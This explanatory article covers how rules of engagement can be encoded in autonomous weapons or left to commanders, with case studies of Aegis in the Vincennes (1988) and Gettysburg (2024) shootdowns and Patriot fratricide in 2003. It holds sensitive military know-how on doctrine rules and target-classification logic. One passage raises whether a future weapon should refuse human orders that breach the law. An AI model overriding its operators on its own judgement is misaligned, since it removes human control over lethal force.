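# Encoding rules of engagement in autonomous weapons or relying on commanders' judgment

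## What rules of engagement are and where a weapon can hold them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a military authority's orders on when, where, how and against whom its forces may use force. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. When a force uses such a weapon for part of an attack, someone has to decide which rules the weapon will apply by itself and which the commander will apply. The commander is the person who decides on or authorizes the attack and is accountable for it.

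The question predates recent progress in AI, because ships and air defence batteries have had weapons that can fire on their own at incoming missiles and aircraft since the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising. It also sees a trend towards loosening the limits on where forces may use these weapons and against which targets, and setting such limits is a large part of what ROE are for.

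### Who writes the rules

At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* treats the order as an early example of rules of engagement (ROE) because it set the circumstances in which infantry could use deadly force, though it adds that the order is too clear and brief to qualify. Modern ROE are long, and those for real operations are usually secret, so outsiders know them mostly from model texts and released documents. The fullest model is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), written by four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. It offers a menu of rules with blanks for the drafter to fill in, such as a ban on approaching within a specified distance of a specified area.

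In the United States, the secretary of defense approves standing rules of engagement (ROE) and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. The current set dates from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request. Commanders then adapt the standing rules to a region and a mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the result to a Russian nesting doll, in which the card in a soldier's pocket fits inside the ROE of the immediate commander, and those fit inside the next commander's, through as many as nine levels. At each level a commander may tighten the rules but not loosen them. Elsewhere, ROE come from national authorities or from the governing body of an organization such as the United Nations.

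Rules of engagement (ROE) combine law, government policy, and the needs of the operation. They may be stricter than the law but never looser, and governments often make them stricter, for instance to keep a host country's support or to avoid widening a war. Policy can change very fast. In March 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised a war with "no stupid rules of engagement", and Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) states in response that ROE must always accord with the laws of war. Because ROE contain both legal and policy limits, engineers who write them into a weapon need to know which limits a minister can lift overnight and which nobody can lift.

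They also need to know how to treat actions the ROE don't mention. The US standing rules are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it. The Sanremo model is restrictive, so apart from self-defence, commanders must assume they have no authority for anything the ROE leave out. When the rules don't clearly cover a case, a person can ask for clarification, and the handbook requires commanders to do so. Software needs a default for such cases, and the two traditions give opposite ones.

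### Self-defence, hostile act and hostile intent

ROE allow troops to use force against others because of who they are or what they do. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, within the law. Otherwise, troops may use force in self-defence, in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own forces or against other people or property that the rules protect. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack. Under the US rules, a unit commander always has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit against either.

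Hostile intent is the harder of the two to recognize. Cole and colleagues list signs such as aiming a weapon, closing to within firing range, directing targeting radar at a ship and ignoring a warning, but they add that no checklist can establish whether intent is hostile. The Department of Defense takes the same view in its rules for sea and air operations, under which commanders are to use their best judgement and whatever information they have. Its definition of "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, which leaves still more to the judgement of the person at the scene.

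Countries also disagree about how far the right of self-defence extends. Gaston (2017) found that most European states base self-defence on their domestic law and read it narrowly, which can limit how their soldiers respond to ambiguous or indirect threats. In a coalition, one country's soldiers might be allowed to fire on an approaching truck when another's are not. A weapon shared by allies would need different settings for each country.

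### The law underneath

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, sets the legal minimum. Three of its principles recur in arguments about autonomous weapons, and their standard wording is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) sets out the three principles with their sources.

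Distinction (Article 48) is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker can expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack (Article 57) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

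Some states, including the United States, are not party to the Protocol, but all three principles still bind them as customary law, which arises from states' general practice. Just Security notes that the United States accepts Article 57 as customary. States do disagree about how much of this work the law requires a human to do.

The word "proportionality" has a second meaning in self-defence, where force is proportionate if its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what is needed to meet the threat. This test is separate from weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the American and Sanremo texts both caution readers against confusing the two. A programmer who wrote one function for both tests would get at least one of them wrong.

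### Three kinds of content

Rules of engagement differ in what it takes to apply them. Some set measurable limits, such as an area, a time or a number of shots. Others depend on a classification, such as whether an object is a tank or whether an aircraft is hostile. The rest require an evaluation, and the usual example is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

One example is an invented rules-of-engagement card for the crew of a launcher that fires loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

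| Line on the card | Kind of content | What applying it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only inside area RED, between 0400 and 0600. | Measurable limit | A position fix and a clock |
| Launch no more than six munitions without new authority. | Measurable limit | A counter |
| Attack only tanks and rocket launchers of the declared hostile force. | Classification | Sensors that can tell a tank from a tractor, and one army's tanks from another's |
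| Do not attack anyone who is surrendering or who is out of the fight through wounds. | Classification | Recognition of a gesture or a bodily condition, often in a poor image |
| You may defend your unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. | Classification, close to evaluation | A reading of what somebody is about to do |
| Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. | Evaluation | A forecast of the harm, a view of what the target is worth, and a judgement between the two |

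The first two lines are easy to build into a machine. Engineers can test them, and everyone agrees on what would count as a breach. They can still fail if an enemy jams satellite navigation or a crew types in the wrong coordinates.

The share of a weapon's targets that are wrongly classified depends on where it is used. Suppose a recognizer correctly flags 99 of every 100 tanks and wrongly flags one in every 100 other vehicles. In a district with ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it will flag about ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so about half of its targets will be wrong. In a stretch of desert with ten tanks and nothing else, the same recognizer will make almost no harmful mistakes. A measurable limit, such as a boundary on where the weapon can operate, can therefore make up for weak classification. This largely explains why forces have mostly used autonomous weapons at sea,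 in the air and in places empty of civilians.

ROE have long dealt with doubtful identification by requiring more than one source. The Sanremo menu lets the drafter require visual identification, or a chosen number or combination of other means, such as thermal imaging, the track's origin and behaviour, and identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that queries an aircraft's transponder and uses the reply to help identify it. The degree of certainty the rules require before an attack is called positive identification. A computer can easily count the sources, but it is much harder to know whether two sources are independent or are repeating the same mistake.

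Hostile intent fits the scheme poorly because the officer has to judge a purpose. A sensor can detect most of the listed signs (range, heading, a radar beam, the lack of a reply), but a fishing boat with a dead radio and a failing engine may show several of them as it drifts towards a warship.

The last line of the card does not even have an agreed unit, because nobody has a common measure for civilian lives and military advantage. Commanders can avoid some of the difficulty by being stricter than the law. For example, Cole and colleagues note that a commander may prohibit any attack that would foreseeably cause collateral damage, or any attack likely to kill more than a specified number of people. A limit on deaths reduces part of the evaluation to comparing numbers, which a machine can do. But a person or machine still has to estimate how many people are in the building, and an attack below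 the limit can still be unlawful if the target has very little military value.

Writing a rule as a series of yes-or-no steps does not make it ready for software. The same handbook's model targeting checklist has eleven steps, nearly all with instructions such as "if no, do not attack", but the work needed to answer them differs greatly. Step 2 requires checking whether the target is on a no-strike list, which a database can do. Step 4 requires judging whether destroying the target would, in current circumstances, offer a definite military advantage, and step 10 requires judging whether the civilian harm would be excessive. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues more broadly that following laws is harder than it looks for any agent, human or machine, because the rules are of many kinds, the meaning of their words varies, and applying them can take reasoning about the whole situation. The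 experts who met for the study by Bruun and colleagues said that one reason to keep people in the decision is that some rules of IHL need judgements of context which nobody can translate into technical indicators. Neither argument applies to the area limit or the shot counter.

### Four places for a constraint

A limit on force can be applied through the commander's order, settings that the crew chooses before activation, software that checks each engagement, or a human approval or veto. A limit that the weapon system itself applies, through its settings or software, is an encoded constraint.

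ROE first apply when a commander decides whether to use the weapon, where to send it and for how long. The reasons for these decisions don't need to be programmed into the weapon. ROE can also reserve a decision for a particular rank. In the handbook's sample orders for a naval embargo, ships may fire to disable a vessel only after the commander of the operation has activated that rule. The Netherlands has argued that commanders exercise meaningful control over autonomous weapons at this planning stage, a position nicknamed the "wider loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) object that this is too permissive. Their objection is strong when a weapon searches for hours, because the plan relies on what the commander knew at the start.

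Before activation, the operator who runs the weapon under the commander's orders translates them into settings for the area, the time window and the target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon will treat as a target. After that, events in the environment trigger the attack. Bruun and colleagues point out that those who configure and deploy such a weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, a critique from a British campaign group, argues that real control requires people to decide how long and over what area the system operates, and to understand its target profiles well enough to know what could set it off by mistake.

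Before each shot, a software check uses current data to compare the proposed engagement with stored rules, and withholds fire if a rule forbids it. It could detect a bus that has driven into the blast radius since the operator entered the settings. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, go further, asking whether a future machine should refuse a human order that breaches IHL or the ROE. The check is limited to what the sensors detect and what the programmers foresaw.

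The last place a weapon system can hold the rules is with the operator at the console, through either an approval rule or a veto rule. Under an approval rule, the weapon doesn't fire until the operator says yes, while under a veto rule it fires unless the operator says no in time. If the operator is distracted for ten seconds, the weapon loses a target under an approval rule but may kill the wrong people under a veto rule.

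One rule can be applied in all four places at once. To enforce a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, the commander can assign a search area well away from it, the operator can draw an exclusion circle on the map, the software can check each predicted point of impact, and a person can look at the picture and decline the strike. These layers do not fail independently, because the first three all rely on the map. If the hospital has moved since the map was made, all three will miss it, and only somebody who sees ambulances in the image has a chance of stopping the strike.

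The timing also matters for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A commander who fixes everything in the order and the settings has to rely on a person or system later in the process to detect that the facts have changed. The Sanremo checklist ends by requiring the attacker to keep monitoring even after the last step permits the attack, and to reassess if circumstances change.

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human role with three phrases. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can intervene. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons counts supervised weapons as autonomous too. The three phrases cover only the fourth place. A weapon with nobody in the loop may still be tightly limited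 in area, time and target, while a person's approval may be the only limit on another weapon. Supervision can also give less control than it seems to. J. F. R. Boddens Hosang, a lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry who writes in a personal capacity, remarks in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that once an automatic defence system has fired, its operator can only shut it down to prevent further shots.

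### Proposals to address the weapon

ROE are traditionally written for people. They regulate when a force may use a weapon and to what effect, while training and manuals cover how to handle it. Boddens Hosang argues that this classic form can cope with autonomous weapons for now, but may eventually need to change from operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE. On the card above, an operator-oriented rule would permit the crew to attack tanks in area RED. A weapon-specific rule might permit this type of munition, with this target profile and a search time of no more than twenty minutes. Marcinko, in *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, also asks whether fully autonomous weapons would need ROE separate from those for the soldiers around them, and how drafters would fit rules made for situations to automated decisions.

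Engineers could test a weapon against weapon-specific rules, but the rules would be hard to keep current. Commanders revise ROE during an operation as the threat and the politics change, and the Sanremo handbook includes message forms for requesting, authorizing and implementing a new rule. A weapon's limits would have to change just as quickly, and only someone with the authority to change them could be allowed to do so.

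Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy gives the ease of revising ROE as one of several reasons to use them for military AI in general. *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Vestner wrote for the Lieber Institute at West Point, also argues that ROE already combine political, military and legal considerations and could include ethical ones, that drafters can tailor them to a particular use, and that they already specify who may change which parameter. In Vestner's examples, ROE could confine an AI system to a zone or a list of tasks, set time checks, prescribe direct, shared or supervisory control for given situations, and require an operator to refer unexpected events up the chain of command. They could also state when a system that has developed new features needs another legal review. Most of these are instructions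 to people about machines, and only the zones, the time checks and the preset instructions on targets could be built into the weapon. Vestner cites no force that has issued such rules, so the case rests on how well the format suits AI. It suits measurable limits, but where a system must classify what it detects, ROE can demand a standard of certainty without ensuring that the sensor meets it.

In *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the British government described human control as something that builds up over a weapon's whole life, from policy and research through requirements, detailed design, legal review and training to use. The defence news site C4ISRNET called this almost a "human-in-the-code" model, in which control comes from how people designed and programmed the machine. Britain's example was a gun system that shoots down rockets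 and mortar shells. It fires too fast for a person to direct it, so people set the parameters for engaging a target beforehand.

The paper required only that any new weapon allow its operators to comply with ROE and targeting policies that humans have set. Design probably cannot guarantee more than that, because an engineer working ten years before a war cannot know its ROE and can only build in the switches, maps and limits that a later commander will need. In a 2023 statement, the UK government kept the idea of building in accountability from concept to deployment and called the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes essential. Article 36 complained that British policy on autonomous weapons mentioned neither control over the duration and area of an operation nor an understanding of target profiles. An operator would have to set these, among other things, before activation,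 and a weapon designed without them could not follow even the first line of the ROE card.

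## Aegis: engagement rules set by the crew, and the errors of 1988 and 2024

Aegis is the air defence system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It links radar, computers and missiles so that one ship can track many aircraft and missiles at once and shoot at several. The crew can enter rules for labelling what the radar detects, alerting operators and firing. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, lists Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. But people decided to fire in the two best-known errors by Aegis ships, when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

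### From radar track to missile

The radar turns each object it detects into a numbered track with a position, course, speed and altitude. Aegis's command and decision system holds these tracks, sends out friend-or-foe (IFF) queries and attaches the replies to them. In the combat information centre, operators give each track an identity such as friendly, unknown or assumed enemy. If the captain decides to engage, one operator selects a missile and another assigns an illuminator, a radar whose signal reflects off the target and guides the missile in its last seconds of flight. Pressing a final button authorizes the launch.

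Crews encode their rules as doctrine statements, which are if-then rules about the features of a track. Real settings are usually secret, but some of those active on Vincennes appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry that Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. One statement made the system send an IFF query once a minute to every track more than five miles away. Others alerted an operator to any inbound aircraft between 45 and 55 miles away, or between 15 and 30. Another, named HIFASTTHR, dealt with very high and very fast tracks. In plain words:

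*If an air track is still unknown, and it is at least 30 miles away, and it is above 55,000 feet, and its speed is between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, then label it "assumed enemy".*

The rule also had upper limits for range and altitude, which the Pentagon blacked out. The table shows the rule applied to two tracks, one invented and one of the airliner that Vincennes shot down, as the ship's radar recorded it about a minute after take-off.

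| Condition | Invented fast, high track | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Still unknown | Yes | No, an operator had already labelled it |
| At least 30 miles away | Yes, 40 miles | Yes, 44 miles |
| Above 55,000 feet | Yes, 60,000 feet | No, 2,500 feet |
| 1,150 to 2,200 knots | Yes, 1,500 knots | No, 232 knots |
| Result | System labels it "assumed enemy" | System does nothing |

No airliner of that type could meet this rule. A written order for the Persian Gulf required crews to mark every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave Iran Air 655 that label as soon as it crossed the coast. The order was itself a simple rule based on a measurable feature, and the operator applied it as mechanically as a computer would have.

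A doctrine statement for firing has the same form, with an order to engage in place of the label. It can test speed, altitude, range, bearing, heading and the IFF reply, but not the pilot's intent. The Vincennes radar could not show its operators how big an aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

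The crew also chooses how much of an engagement the system carries out. In manual mode, operators perform each step. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares to engage tracks that match a doctrine statement, and operators decide whether to go ahead. A third mode, Auto SM (for Standard Missile), automates more of the preparation but still needs a person to fire. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at any track that matches the statement unless somebody stops it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy makes special allowance for supervised defences of this kind.

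The captain decides which statements and modes to activate, and can use different modes for different threats. On Vincennes, standing orders gave authority to release weapons only to the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. Switching on Auto-Special amounts to using that authority in advance, for every track that may later fit the rule. In all four modes, no missile can leave the ship until somebody turns a key-operated switch. The ship's rapid-firing gun, a separate last line of defence, had a similar block. On the day of the shooting, the one working mount was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on.

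### The rules in force on 3 July 1988

Vincennes was in the Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and American commanders then received revised ROE, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be fired on.

The ROE required positive identification before a commander could declare an aircraft hostile and engage it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Under a supplementary order, crews were to respond to an unidentified aircraft that ignored their radio calls by locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares, flashing searchlights, training the guns, and firing warning shots. If the aircraft kept coming and the commander judged an attack imminent, the commander had both the right and the responsibility to fire.

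Under these orders, the pilot of an innocent aircraft had few ways to show that it was harmless. The orders listed suicide attack as the most serious threat, probably by a craft that would behave normally until the last moment, so normal behaviour was little evidence of innocence. Fogarty also noted that airliners don't usually carry equipment that would alert the pilot to a radar lock.

Crews' experience also misled them, because nearly every aircraft they had challenged was military, even though many airliners flew in the region. In the month before the shooting, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July.

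### Seven minutes

At 06:43 UTC, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats after some of the boats shot at Vincennes' helicopter. Four minutes later, Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ranges and altitudes in this table come from Vincennes' data tapes.

| Time (UTC) | Range | Altitude | In the combat information centre |
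|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles | 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet | Crew members report an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superiors that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; they agree but order a warning first |
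| 06:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending follow within the minute |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 miles | over 12,300 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | First missile leaves the launcher |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

All 290 people on board died.

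The F-14 report began with an IFF reading. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. The identification supervisor was using a separate IFF device that picks up replies from one chosen range. The supervisor set it on the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and didn't move it for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. The device showed a Mode II code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals much further than usual. The command and decision system, which attaches a reply only when it can match it to a track, recorded only the correct Mode III code for the airliner.

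The crew considered that the aircraft might be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published timetable and reported no flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai keeps a different time from Bandar Abbas. Another crew member jumped up and told Rogers it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this and carried on.

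The second error is harder to explain. The system recorded a steady climb from take-off to impact, and the altitudes that reached Rogers were right until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, and repeated this whenever the circuit was free, although the petty officer's own display showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort what they see to fit what they expect. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed as it fell, about half a minute after the missile hit it.

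Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on a senior officer for information about aircraft. That officer did not check the console directly in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing, and passed on reports that it was descending. The ship's large screens could not display altitude in real time.

Aegis delayed the launch, but for reasons unrelated to the aircraft's identity. The inexperienced officer coordinating air defence kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the missile supervisor asked for an illuminator more than twenty times before that officer completed the sequence. The interlocks checked that people had given the necessary orders in the right form, not whether the target was a fighter.

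### Would the machine have done better?

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been his only source of information. This supports encoded rules, because a rule for engaging diving fighters or low-flying missiles would not have applied to Iran Air 655.

The two senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and argued that even without the F-14 report the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He thought the decisive facts were that the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight toward the ship and had not answered warnings, and that the crew was in a gunfight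 and had very little time.

If Crowe was right, automation might not have saved the airliner. A programmer could turn most of that list into a doctrine statement, and every condition in it would have been true. The correct altitude would have helped only if a rule had used it. Fogarty's team proposed a similar rule, under which US forces would presume that aircraft crossing the Gulf above 25,000 feet were no threat. Crist rejected the plan to announce this to Iran because, he said, the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter. Iran Air 655 was cleared only to 14,000 feet, so it would not have qualified anyway. Crist did order a correction to the guidance that marked every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

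### Critics of the official account

Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, but Fogarty's report rejected the charge, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported at the time. The recordings support Fogarty, because in the last minutes the crew addressed the aircraft over the military distress frequency as an "Iranian F-14", which makes little sense if they knew it was an Airbus.

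Other criticisms are better supported. The Pentagon's first public account contained errors that all favoured the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. It was actually climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

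Some analysts blame Rogers for being too aggressive and for being in the gunfight at all. Fogarty found that the boats had fired first and then turned towards the American ships, and he considered the response proper. But the report also records that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, although its crew, in radio warnings to the airliner, said the ship was in international waters. The ROE allowed ships to enter Iranian waters only to pursue an attacker that still posed an imminent threat.

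The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft on radar. Members of its crew read the Mode III code and took the aircraft for a scheduled airliner. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the frigate's captain judged it no threat and turned to another contact only seconds before Vincennes fired. The comparison is not quite fair, since the aircraft was not heading for Sides and Sides was not fighting gunboats, but it does show that a crew could identify the aircraft correctly with the equipment of the day.

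Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran because it let an airliner fly into a battle. Fogarty agreed that Iran shared the blame, but also found that the control tower had not warned the pilot, that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency, and that the Navy's warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and the crew, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that it faulted the officer who had passed unverified information to Rogers.

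### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later, the cruiser Gettysburg was commanding air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with drones and cruise missiles. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier. The crew of one jet ejected just before a missile hit it. Another missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

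The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* both quote it at length. The crew of Vincennes had misread largely correct data from the system, whereas the people at the consoles on Gettysburg did not know that much of their identification data was missing or stale.

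Link 16, the data network through which friendly aircraft report their identity and position, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had intermittent faults. Some replies were stale, some did not appear and some did not match their tracks. The War Zone adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land and restored it only shortly before the shooting, and that a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The crew believed that all the friendly jets had landed. They tagged the two still in the air as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

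The ships' lack of training together made this worse. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes the lack of training together and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they see an error. A commentator on the investigation told Task & Purpose that the watchstanders were not adequately trained or proficient.

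Investigators nevertheless put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Washington Times (2025) reports that multiple data points should have shown that the jets were friendly. According to Breaking Defense (2025), investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Supervision from outside the ship failed too. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The ship fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other, so a quick order could at best have spared the second jet.

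Gettysburg also had an encoded constraint that should have stopped both shots. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains that the missile system automatically queries the target before a launch in Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer. If a valid reply comes back, the system will not fire. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on people with knowledge of the events. He believes that software faults unknown to the crew were delaying Mode 5 replies and other messages inside the command and decision system. The Navy has not confirmed every detail, but its officers told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

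The block worked only if it received a reply. Without one, it did not stop the missile, whether an enemy had failed to reply or a message was stuck. The crew had the same default. In Eyer's account, a ship under attack was to shoot anything it could not positively identify as friendly. Holding fire until a target was proven hostile would have protected the jets but exposed the carrier to every missile whose identity was in doubt. ARI argues that failures of this kind are design problems more than operator problems, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. This argument fits the software fault better than the training or the unanswered calls to stop.

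The two inquiries also judged their captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had received. The Gettysburg investigators asked whether the decision was right given all the information available to the captain. Rogers would have fared worse under the second test, because the correct altitude was on a console a few feet away. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is also closer to the second test, because it covers what a commander could reasonably have found out.

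### Missiles and aircraft

Short rules based on measurable features suit the job the Navy built Aegis to do. Little else on radar looks like an anti-ship missile flying low and fast over open water, and a crew may have only seconds to respond. Between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shooting, the Houthis tried to engage Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the investigation. The Navy had disclosed no hit on any of its warships by then. Both crews and doctrine statements contributed to that record, and nobody has published figures that separate their effects.

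Aircraft using a nearby airport or carrier may fly towards the ship on their normal route, at speeds and heights that a hostile aircraft could also choose, so the decision to fire depends on identification. Army Patriot batteries had the same difficulty with friendly aircraft in 2003. Once an operator has given a track the wrong identity, a doctrine statement will act on it, and so will a crew that follows its ROE. In both 1988 and 2024, evidence from outside the chain that produced the wrong identity could have corrected it, such as the altitude on a neighbouring console, the report of a frigate that had recognized an airliner, or the knowledge of people on the carrier who, by Eyer's account, knew all along that the jet was theirs. Gettysburg's first target was a tanker aircraft coming in to land, which had refuelled the second target shortly before.

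## Patriot: the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

An Aegis captain can tailor the system's rules to each deployment. In 2003, crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, had far less control over its rules. Scharre (2018) writes in *Army of None* that crews could choose from a handful of operating modes, but that designers had written the rules within those modes years earlier. During the invasion of Iraq that spring, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it.

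### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe the two main jobs in the van. A tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides what to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. The battery normally exchanges data with a battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries.

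The computer classifies a track largely by how it flies. A ballistic missile follows an arc, like a thrown ball, which an aircraft in level flight does not. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, descends towards the radar, and so does a fighter coming in to land at an air base that the battery protects. Friend-or-foe (IFF) replies are supposed to separate these two. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes an RAF board of inquiry, the computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. In plain words, the rule worked roughly like this:

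*If a track is descending towards the radar, and its flight fits that of some known anti-radiation missile, and it does not answer IFF, then label it "anti-radiation missile".*

The computer's label determined whether the crew's orders allowed them to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and crews could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. A jet was therefore fairly safe from Patriot unless the computer mislabelled it as a missile, which meant that software now did much of the work of positive identification.

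In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless the crew stops it. Crews can set the mode separately for each type of threat, and in both modes they can abort an interceptor in flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, criticizes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement as it develops.

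One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct every step. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and relied on automatic mode too readily.

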